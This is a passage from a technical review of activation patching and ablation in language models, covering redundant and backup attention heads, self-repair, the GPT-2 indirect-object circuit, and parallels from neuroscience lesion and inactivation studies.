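Noising A starts from the top row and switches A off. The OR circuit stays at 4, an effect of 0, while the AND circuit drops to 0, an effect of 4. Denoising A starts from the bottom row and switches A on. The OR circuit rises to 4, an effect of 4, while the AND circuit stays at 0, an effect of 0. The interaction effect is therefore 0 − 4 = −4 for the OR circuit and 4 − 0 = +4 for the AND circuit. The numbers are the same for head B.

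A noising scan of the OR circuit thus measures zero effect for both heads. Heimersheim and Nanda add a component C that reads from A and B and is the only one of the three connected to the output. The noising scan finds C, since switching it off blocks the signal from both heads. An investigator would see one strong component and might call it the cause, although C only passes on what either head supplies. Denoising finds all three components. In the AND circuit, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C.

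The denoising scan of the OR circuit can also mislead. It attributes the whole effect to A, but if a developer disables A for that reason, the model still answers the request exactly as before.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used differences between the noising and denoising scans to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labeled connections AND if they appeared only under noising, OR if they appeared only under denoising, and ADDER if they appeared under both, meaning that their contributions add up. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, removing one OR connection barely changed the output. That check is partly circular, because the sorting already relied on similar interventions. A more informative finding is that the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with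 the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

Automated searches often remove connections one after another and keep those whose removal matters. If a search tries A first in an OR circuit, removing A's connection changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing B's connection then drops the score to 0, so the search keeps it. If the search had tried B first, it would have kept A's connection instead. Chen and colleagues repeated such searches with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. On the name task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another more than circuits found by combining noising and denoising. The extra disagreement averaged about 22 connections for a greedy search and 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep.

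Attribution patching has a different problem with the OR circuit. When both heads are active, a small change to either one doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero and a noising search misses both heads.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers studied this problem long before activation patching existed. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. The second condition is the "but for" test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the test's weakness with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test implies that neither rock broke it. Such cases are called overdetermination. Noising applies the "but for" test to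 a component, so it implies that neither head A nor head B is a cause.

The standard reply, from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, is to keep the test but run it under a contingency, with some other variable fixed at a chosen value. In their example, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second match is held unlit, the fire depends on the first, so the first match counts as a cause. By the same argument, so does the second. For the two heads, the test is to noise A in a run where B is already off, which lowers the score from 4 to 0.

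A test for causation that allowed any contingency would count too many things as causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup assassin stands by. If the first assassin had not acted, the death would have depended on the backup's presence, but the backup did not kill the victim. Likewise, a backup component in a model contributed nothing to this harmful answer, but it may be why removing the active component will not prevent the next one.

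*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. When lightning and a dropped match would each have burned the forest on its own, neither is a cause by itself under this definition, but the two together are. The equivalent experiment on a network is to switch off both heads together. Both versions of the definition therefore require interventions on more than one component.

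Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Backup heads are an example of preemption. Overdetermination could arise through saturation, where two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, so with one active the other adds little. When Mueller wrote, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, and Mueller thought that the effects of several causes would more often add together. The perfect OR circuit is therefore an idealisation, and in practice a redundant component may still have a small effect of its own.

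Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating components where they are active and by inserting high activations where they are not. Mueller warns that accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable could make the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the missed components would be concentrated in those behaviours.

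### Sufficient but not necessary

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no component saturates or replaces another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which each component adds a number to a score and the sign of the total decides between two answers. If component i contributes cᵢ, then

change from patching = cᵢ(source run) − cᵢ(receiving run)

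change from ablation = −cᵢ(receiving run)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on how large that contribution is in one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small.

Khemais's proof uses an example that works for two or more components. With two heads, each contributes +1 on a prompt the model answers and −0.5 on one it refuses, and nothing else contributes. The model complies when the total is positive.

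| Prompt | Intervention on one head | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused | none | −1 | refuses |
| refused | patch in the activation from the answered prompt | +0.5 | complies |
| refused | ablate | −0.5 | refuses |
| answered | none | +2 | complies |
| answered | ablate | +1 | complies |

Patching either head is enough to turn the refusal into compliance. But ablating just one of them changes neither the refusal nor the compliance, so by that test neither head is necessary for either decision. An investigator would therefore judge each head decisive from patching alone but dispensable from ablation alone.

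Khemais calls this redundancy, but it differs from the OR circuit because the heads' contributions add, so the interaction is zero. Noising one head on the answered prompt lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, and denoising one head also changes it by 1.5. Each head therefore accounts for half of the total gap of 3 in both directions. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from measuring only whether the decision flipped, and a continuous score would remove that part.

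Khemais also trained small transformers to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the key shown was the real one or a coded version. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP block between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, but ablating the same site left 57% of answers correct. The site was therefore sufficient in most cases and necessary in fewer than half. This result shows that the mismatch occurs in trained models, but one network on an artificial task gives little evidence of how common it is in large ones.

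### Dormant backups

A backup component can be harder to find than either head in the OR circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the experimenter measures each one only in the intact model. Their proof constructs a case. Let q be 1 while a primary component is present and 0 after its removal, and let b be the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless the experimenter ablates it. In units of the compliance score used above, the output is

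score = 4 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

A third component, n, is also active but does not appear in the formula. When the primary component is present, q is 1, so the term containing b is zero and the score is 4 for any value of b.

| Components removed | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| backup b | 4 |
| irrelevant component n | 4 |
| primary | 4 |
| primary and n | 4 |
| primary and b | 0 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, the same gradient (zero) and the same ablation effect (zero), so any score computed from those three quantities is the same for both. Distinguishing them requires removing the primary component first.

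The proposition does not cover denoising, which uses a second prompt. If the primary component and b are both inactive on a refused prompt, copying in b's activation from the answered prompt raises the score from 0 to 4, so denoising finds this backup. This works only because b was already active on the answered prompt, even though it had no effect on the score there. Another kind of backup may stay inactive until the primary component fails. Patching such a backup alone does not detect it in either direction, because denoising copies an inactive state into the refused run and noising has nothing to remove.

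To find backup components, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary component removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked most of the documented backup heads in GPT-2 small highly. It takes only about twice as much compute as an ordinary scan, but the experimenter has to know which component to remove first. That component is harder to identify when the backup is perfect, as in the table, because ablating the primary component has no effect either. Denoising can identify it, because copying in the primary component's activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

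### Patching several components together

Once researchers have ranked single components, they usually patch or ablate the top ones as a set, expecting the set's effect to reflect the individual scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two can differ by an exact amount. For two components,

effect of noising A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

The cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. For larger sets, the theorem includes one such term for every pair, triple and so on, up to the whole set. Ten components have 10 individual effects and 1,013 cross-interactions, and single patches measure none of the cross-interactions.

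| Arrangement | Sum of separate noising effects | Joint noising effect | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR circuit | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 | +4 |
| AND circuit | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Two heads that each add 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

The signs are opposite to those of the interaction effect in the single-component decomposition, where the OR circuit gave −4. The interaction effect compares noising one head with denoising it. The cross-interaction compares removing two heads together with removing them separately, so it is positive when each head hides the other's effect.

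Testing every pair of heads would expose the two-head OR circuit, but not a three-head version. If any one of three heads suffices, removing one or two changes nothing, while removing all three lowers the score by 4. The individual effects and pairwise interaction terms are all zero, and the whole effect appears in the three-way term.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a cross-interaction in GPT-2 small on the name task. Noising the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the other 118 heads help or hurt the task depends on the state of the circuit. They raised the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when it was noised.

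Ablating an additional component can even reverse the error, so the effect of ablating one component may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it with another. In one of Khemais's networks, ablating a single head made the model decode keys that needed no decoding on 93% of the relevant prompts. When Khemais also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the model instead read coded keys literally on 98% of the relevant prompts and handled uncoded keys almost perfectly.

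### Many small contributions

In a distributed mechanism, no component can produce the behaviour alone, and none masks another's effect. Suppose the compliance score is −2 on the refused prompt and +2 on the answered one, and 200 components each contribute 0.02 to the difference. Together they account for the whole gap of 4, but each accounts for only 0.5% of it, so a scan that keeps only components above 2% would find none of them.

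Patching in both directions does not help here. Noising and denoising each give 0.02 and the interaction is zero, so the agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence that the components are irrelevant. The experimenter would have to patch at least 101 of the 200 components to change the decision, and any 101 would work.

Small effects are also hard to measure. If the effect of one component varies across prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 256 pairs has a standard error of 0.0125. An effect of 0.02 is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero. In a scan of 1,000 components with no true effect, about 110 would appear at least that far from zero by chance. Cutting the standard error to 0.005 would take 1,600 pairs.

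Patching groups works better because fifty of the 200 components together move the score by 1, which is easy to detect. The joint effect of all 200 equals the sum of their separate effects, whereas in an OR circuit the joint noising effect is far larger than the sum. Comparing the joint effect with the sum therefore helps to distinguish distributed mechanisms from redundant ones, but it requires a score on which contributions add. On the logit scale, 200 contributions of 0.02 add up to 4. If the score is instead the proportional change in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, each component alone raises the ratio by about 2%, and the separate changes add up to about 4. The joint change is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, because the increases multiply. This may explain part of the gap that Vig and colleagues found between the separate and joint effects of neurons in GPT-2, since they used a score of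 this kind.

Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed significantly more to GPT-2 small's output than AND or OR connections did. This fits Mueller's expectation that effects in networks mostly add, but it does not show that each contribution is small. When many components each contribute a little, asking which one caused the answer is not useful, because an accurate localisation would name a large group.

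### The cost of searching sets

Testing every set of components would find any redundant mechanism among them, but the number of sets grows too fast to test them all. Gong and colleagues report that ablating each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B once, over 48 prompts, took 180 seconds on one GPU. The times below are estimates for a model with 1,000 heads at that rate.

| Heads per set | Number of sets | Time on one GPU |
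|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 1 day |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 11 months |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 230 years |

Testing every pair of heads is feasible, and a developer with a thousand GPUs could test every triple in a working day. But this assumes that each head is a single unit across the whole prompt. Testing each head separately at 20 token positions gives 20,000 units and about 200 million pairs. Even without separating positions, 1,000 heads can be combined into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, a 302-digit number, so no amount of hardware could test them all.

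Greedy search avoids most of this computation by building a set one component at a time, each time adding the one that improves the score most. Mueller suggests it as a reasonable compromise, but whether it works depends on the score. In the two-head OR circuit, noising either head alone has no effect, so a greedy search by noising cannot identify either head at the first step. A greedy search by denoising adds A, which gains the full 4, and then leaves out B because adding it would not improve the score.

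*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead scores each set of heads by how much of the behaviour disappears when the heads are removed plus how much returns when they are restored. Head A alone scores 0 + 4 = 4 and the pair scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the search adds B. The search still fails on the three-head version, because adding a second head raises neither part of the score. The paper cautions that its comparisons do not isolate the benefit of greedy search over ranking single heads by the same objective.

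Another way to shorten the search is to group components by function and remove whole groups. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by disabling all the heads that copied the right name to the output. Chen and colleagues found that OR connections mostly come from heads with the same function, which suggests that such groups are a sensible place to look. But grouping heads requires a hypothesis about what they do, and an investigator examining an unfamiliar harmful answer may not have one.

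## Lesion and inactivation studies in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have inferred what brain regions do from the effects of damage for about 150 years, so they encountered redundancy and indirect effects long before anyone patched a language model. They have also tested this method of inference in animals and on a computer chip that engineers already understood.

### Lesions, inactivation and stimulation

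A lesion is permanent damage to part of the brain, from a stroke or injury in a patient or from surgery in an animal. If the patient or animal can no longer do something afterwards, the researcher infers that the damaged area was necessary for it. Researchers use the same reasoning when they ablate part of an artificial neural network.

A stroke damages the tissue that the blocked blood vessel supplied, so certain areas of the brain tend to be lost together. If strokes that destroy area X usually destroy its neighbour Y as well, Y will look necessary for whatever X does. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) showed in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* that the standard method, which tests each small volume of the brain separately, assigns functions to the wrong places for this reason.

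In animals, researchers can also silence a brain area temporarily by cooling it, injecting a drug, or using optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a trade-off common to all these methods. Silencing too much tissue exaggerates the area's importance, but silencing too little may leave enough working to sustain the behaviour.

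Stimulation tests whether activity in an area can produce the behaviour, much as denoising does in a network. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, uses the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both control rapid eye movements. Electrically stimulating either area makes the eyes move. Permanently removing either one causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. Single lesions therefore understate the role of both areas, just as noising understates the role of the two heads in an OR circuit.

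### Double dissociation

A deficit on one task after damage to a brain area is weak evidence that the area is specialised for that task, because the task may simply be harder than the others. To rule out difficulty as the only explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another area impairs B but not A.

A classic lesion study, *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (1995), tested three patients on two kinds of learning. The patients saw or heard stimuli, some of which were paired with another stimulus that triggers an involuntary bodily response. The patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain learned which stimuli were paired with the trigger but never developed a bodily response to them. The patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides developed the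 response but didn't learn which stimuli were paired with the trigger. The third patient, with damage to both structures, did neither.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning depend on different structures, but a double dissociation does not always reveal two separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a counterexample from Plaut (1995), who trained one artificial network to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed signals back. Abstract words relied more on the feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words, although the network had no separate module for either kind of word.

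Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs support from other evidence. Similarly, if ablating one set of heads stops a model from refusing questions about weapons, and ablating another stops it from refusing questions about fraud, the model may still not have a separate mechanism for each topic.

### Skills that survive lesions but not inactivation

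Temporary inactivation seemed to avoid one weakness of lesions, since it gives an animal no time to relearn a skill by other means. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) tested whether inactivation correctly identifies an area's function, using two learned skills that earlier lesion studies had shown to survive the loss of a particular brain area.

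The first skill was a movement sequence. Rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to earn water. Rats without motor cortex could still do this. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, their performance collapsed, although the drug reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The researchers later removed one of these rats' motor cortex, and ten days after surgery it performed as well as before. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in another five rats.

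The second skill was the courtship song of zebra finches. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. They injected muscimol into Nif in five other birds, which then produced the variable, unstructured sounds typical of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

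To see what happened during the two silent days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif, HVC's activity fell immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern was back to normal by the third.

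Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC can time the song by itself but needs a certain level of input to work. When Nif suddenly goes silent, many HVC neurons no longer reach their firing threshold. Over the following hours and days they become more excitable, and the song returns. Relearning can't account for the recovery in the first group of birds, which hadn't sung in between, or in the lesioned rats, which hadn't practised the lever task. A simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons reproduced the slower, prematurely ended songs and their recovery, though other mechanisms could do the same. The circuits behind the rats' skill were not known well enough to test the explanation directly.

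Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour depends on its activity but not on any information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Temporarily silencing either kind of area can abolish the behaviour, so that result alone does not distinguish them. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery after a lesion is also ambiguous, since either the area was never directly involved or another area has taken over.

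Remote effects can also depend on the task. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) describes a patient with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Activity in part of the left frontal cortex was abnormally low when the patient read successfully but normal when the patient named objects, so a test of object naming alone would have missed the disturbance.

### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

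Animal experiments do not show whether lesions would be more informative if researchers could make them perfectly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, made such lesions in a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they tested. In each run of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, they disabled one transistor by forcing it to stay on and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of the game.

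| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but this doesn't affect the argument. Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Whether breaking one stops a game depends on which operations that game needs before its first frame, so a fourth game would probably divide the transistors differently. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that the 186 transistors in the second row were specialised for particular games.

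The interventions were exact, and the transistors in the second row were necessary for drawing that first frame under the conditions tested. But it would be a mistake to name a component's function after the behaviour that failed. Similarly, an attention head whose removal stops a model from refusing one kind of request might have a more general function, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

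Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip ran, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Knowing in advance that chips contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

### Degeneracy

Brains can often perform a task in more than one way. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Degeneracy is a biological source of the overdetermination and backup mechanisms described above.

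Early brain-imaging researchers hoped to find areas that were both necessary and sufficient for a task. *Modules and brain mapping* calls this ambition misguided, because if two areas can each do the task, neither is necessary. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why the two usual methods both miss such cases. If both areas are active in scans of healthy people, the scans can't show that either alone would be enough, and patients who have lost only one may perform normally.

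Simple probabilities show how rarely the evidence turns up by chance. Suppose that each of two areas is damaged in 20% of patients, independently of the other. If the task needs both areas, a patient has a deficit when at least one is damaged:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

If either area is enough, both must be damaged:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Only 4% of patients would then have a deficit, compared with 36%, and a researcher studying them one at a time would have to notice that they all had the same two injuries.

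*Modules and brain mapping* illustrates the point with three patients. Two each had damage to only one of three regions of the left hemisphere (the putamen, the insula and the parietal cortex) and could read normally. The third had damage to all three and read poorly. The authors infer that one reading pathway runs through the putamen and insula and another through the parietal cortex. Three patients is a small sample, and the third patient's more widespread damage might have impaired reading for other reasons. But a separate scanning study of healthy readers supports the inference. People with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex, as one would expect if people differ in which pathway they favour.

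### Averaging over combinations

Once researchers have results for many combinations of lesions, they need a way to divide the credit among the parts. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. They demonstrated it on a neural model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain areas.

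The calculation starts with every component removed and restores them one at a time in some order. Each component gets credit for the change in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of components restored before i, and v is the system's performance when only the listed components are intact. For the two-head circuits described earlier, where the compliance score is either 0 or 4, the credits are:

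| Order of restoration | OR circuit: A, B | AND circuit: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| B, then A | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The method finds both heads in the OR circuit, even though noising either one alone has no effect. It also works when any one of three heads is enough, a case that testing every pair misses. Each head comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 4/3.

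However, the averages are identical for the two circuits, so a Shapley value can't show whether disabling one head would stop the behaviour. The researcher has to check the individual combinations to find out. The Shapley value describes what a component adds across all combinations, so it doesn't identify what caused one particular answer. For example, a dormant backup that could completely replace the active component would receive half the credit, even though it contributed nothing to that answer.

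The other difficulty is the number of experiments, because the calculation needs a result for every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed experiments on how the worm *C. elegans* finds chemicals. Eight pairs of sensory neurons give 256 combinations, of which the original experimenters had tested 31. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on those 31 to predict the rest. On experiments left out of its training, the model explained 65–80% of the variation, depending on the chemical. One pair of neurons, ASE, mattered most for every chemical. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that worms did better on average without it. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxins.

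Researchers could directly test any combination of heads in a language model, but there are too many to test them all, so they would have to sample random orders for restoring the heads. At the speed Gong and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, restoring all the heads in one order over 48 prompts would take about three minutes, and 1,000 orders would take about two days on one GPU. Many of the sampled combinations would lack hundreds of heads. A model missing that many may fail at almost everything, so some of the credit assigned to heads would reflect general damage rather than effects specific to the behaviour.

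### The case for keeping lesions

Neuroscientists still use lesions despite these results. Vaidya, Pujara and colleagues (2019) argue in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience* that permanent lesions provide vital data that other methods don't. Otchy and colleagues' experiments support this, since it took both inactivation and lesions to identify the roles of motor cortex and Nif as permissive. Inactivation showed that these areas can affect the learned skills, and lesions showed that the skills don't depend on information from them. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015) in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that any single manipulation may show only part of the picture.

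For degenerate systems, Price and Friston propose alternating between lesion studies and scans of both healthy people and patients. If a patient still performs a task well, a scan can suggest which areas now support it. Researchers can then test this by studying patients who also have damage to those areas. Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads applies similar logic to a network.

But adding more kinds of data doesn't guarantee an explanation. Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip's activity and found transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, even though those transistors had no direct role in setting it.

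### What carries over to language models

Redundancy and off-target disturbance also complicate ablation in language models. Setting a head's output to zero resembles silencing Nif, since both deprive later stages of their usual input. In Otchy and colleagues' terms, mean ablation removes a head's instructive role while preserving much of its permissive role, but only if the average leaves later layers in a state they normally encounter.

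Language models also compensate for damage, but by a different process. HVC recovered because its neurons changed over hours and days. When a language model compensates for an ablation within one forward pass, its weights stay fixed. Later components respond to a changed residual stream, and the effect ends with the run. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a closer biological parallel, in which researchers silenced a small group of active cells in the hippocampus and previously quiet cells became active in real time. Slow recovery in a network would require further training, so an experimenter can't separate permissive from instructive components by ablating one and waiting, as Otchy and colleagues did with their animals.

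Ablating parts of a neural network avoids many of the practical problems of brain lesion studies, such as drugs leaking into neighbouring tissue or shared blood vessels making certain areas fail together. The experimenter can rerun the same prompt exactly, undo any ablation, and patch any site with the activation from another run. Jonas and Kording had similar control over their simulated chip and still learned little from breaking its parts, partly because booting a game uses so many operations at once. They wanted more control over the running program, and matched prompts give patching some of it, but only to the extent that the two prompts differ in a single computation.

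## Tests in circuits that are already understood

Jonas and Kording could judge lesions on the Atari chip because engineers already knew how the chip worked. The closest equivalent in a trained language model is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. Researchers worked out this circuit largely by hand, so they can check whether a patching method misses heads that the model relies on or picks out sites that the model doesn't use.

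### The indirect object circuit

The name task from earlier sections is called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary", the indirect object, minus the logit of "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues measured an average score of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. A score of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

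The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | record "John" at the position just after it |
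| Induction heads | 4 | use that record to signal, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
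| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Separate tests support these roles. Given any name to attend to, each name mover ranked that name among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, while an average head did so less than 20% of the time. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John". The S-inhibition heads mainly convey where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

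Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They disabled the three they had found, all at once, and the score fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path-patching search in the damaged model, found other heads now writing the name to the output, and labelled the eight strongest as backups. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two tended to copy the subject.

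Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers, the heads that normally do the copying, lowered the score by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the score rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. An investigator who ablated only the name movers could easily conclude that they hardly matter.

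Single-head patches are misleading in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head between sentences from the task and matching sentences with three unrelated names. Denoising the name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) raised the score by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Noising it lowered the score by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

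Denoising fails on a different part of the circuit. It ranked only one of the nine previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads in the top 26, while noising ranked all nine there. Restoring one of these heads does little because its effect depends on other heads that still have their activations from the prompt with unrelated names.

The label "backup" also covers different behaviours. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they work alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. Head 10.2 is closer to a true backup because its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 hurts the task by 0.36 when the name movers are present but helps it by 0.24 when they are removed.

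Larger knockouts are no easier to interpret. As described earlier, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising all 144 heads does less damage than noising just the circuit's 26. This held for 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so it was not caused by a few odd sentences. The damage from a knockout therefore depends on what the surviving components do, as well as on what the removed ones did.

The circuit is an imperfect standard to test against. With every other head ablated, it still reaches 87% of the full model's score. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a greedy search found sets for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score of 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit's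 26 heads don't include.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups to form, though it may have contributed to them in GPT-2.

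Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was how much the layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing the output also deprives later layers of information. In most layers the fall was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated.

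Two changes in later layers explained the gap. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

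The MLP response produces self-repair even though no other component takes over the removed head's job. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens.

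Some of the repair came from layer normalisation, the step in which a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before converting it to logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the smaller divisor scales this up by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

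Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the divisor fixed during the ablation. They also traced the MLP response to small sets of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

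More speculatively, they suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it only if the residual stream shows that it hasn't been done yet. In GPT-2, when they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names too. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

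Self-repair is a less serious problem for finding important components than these results might suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. A head whose measured effect shrinks by half or more will usually still stand out from hundreds of heads with almost no effect. Name mover 9.9, for example, still ranks twelfth out of 144 heads, even though its noising effect is only 11% of its denoising effect.

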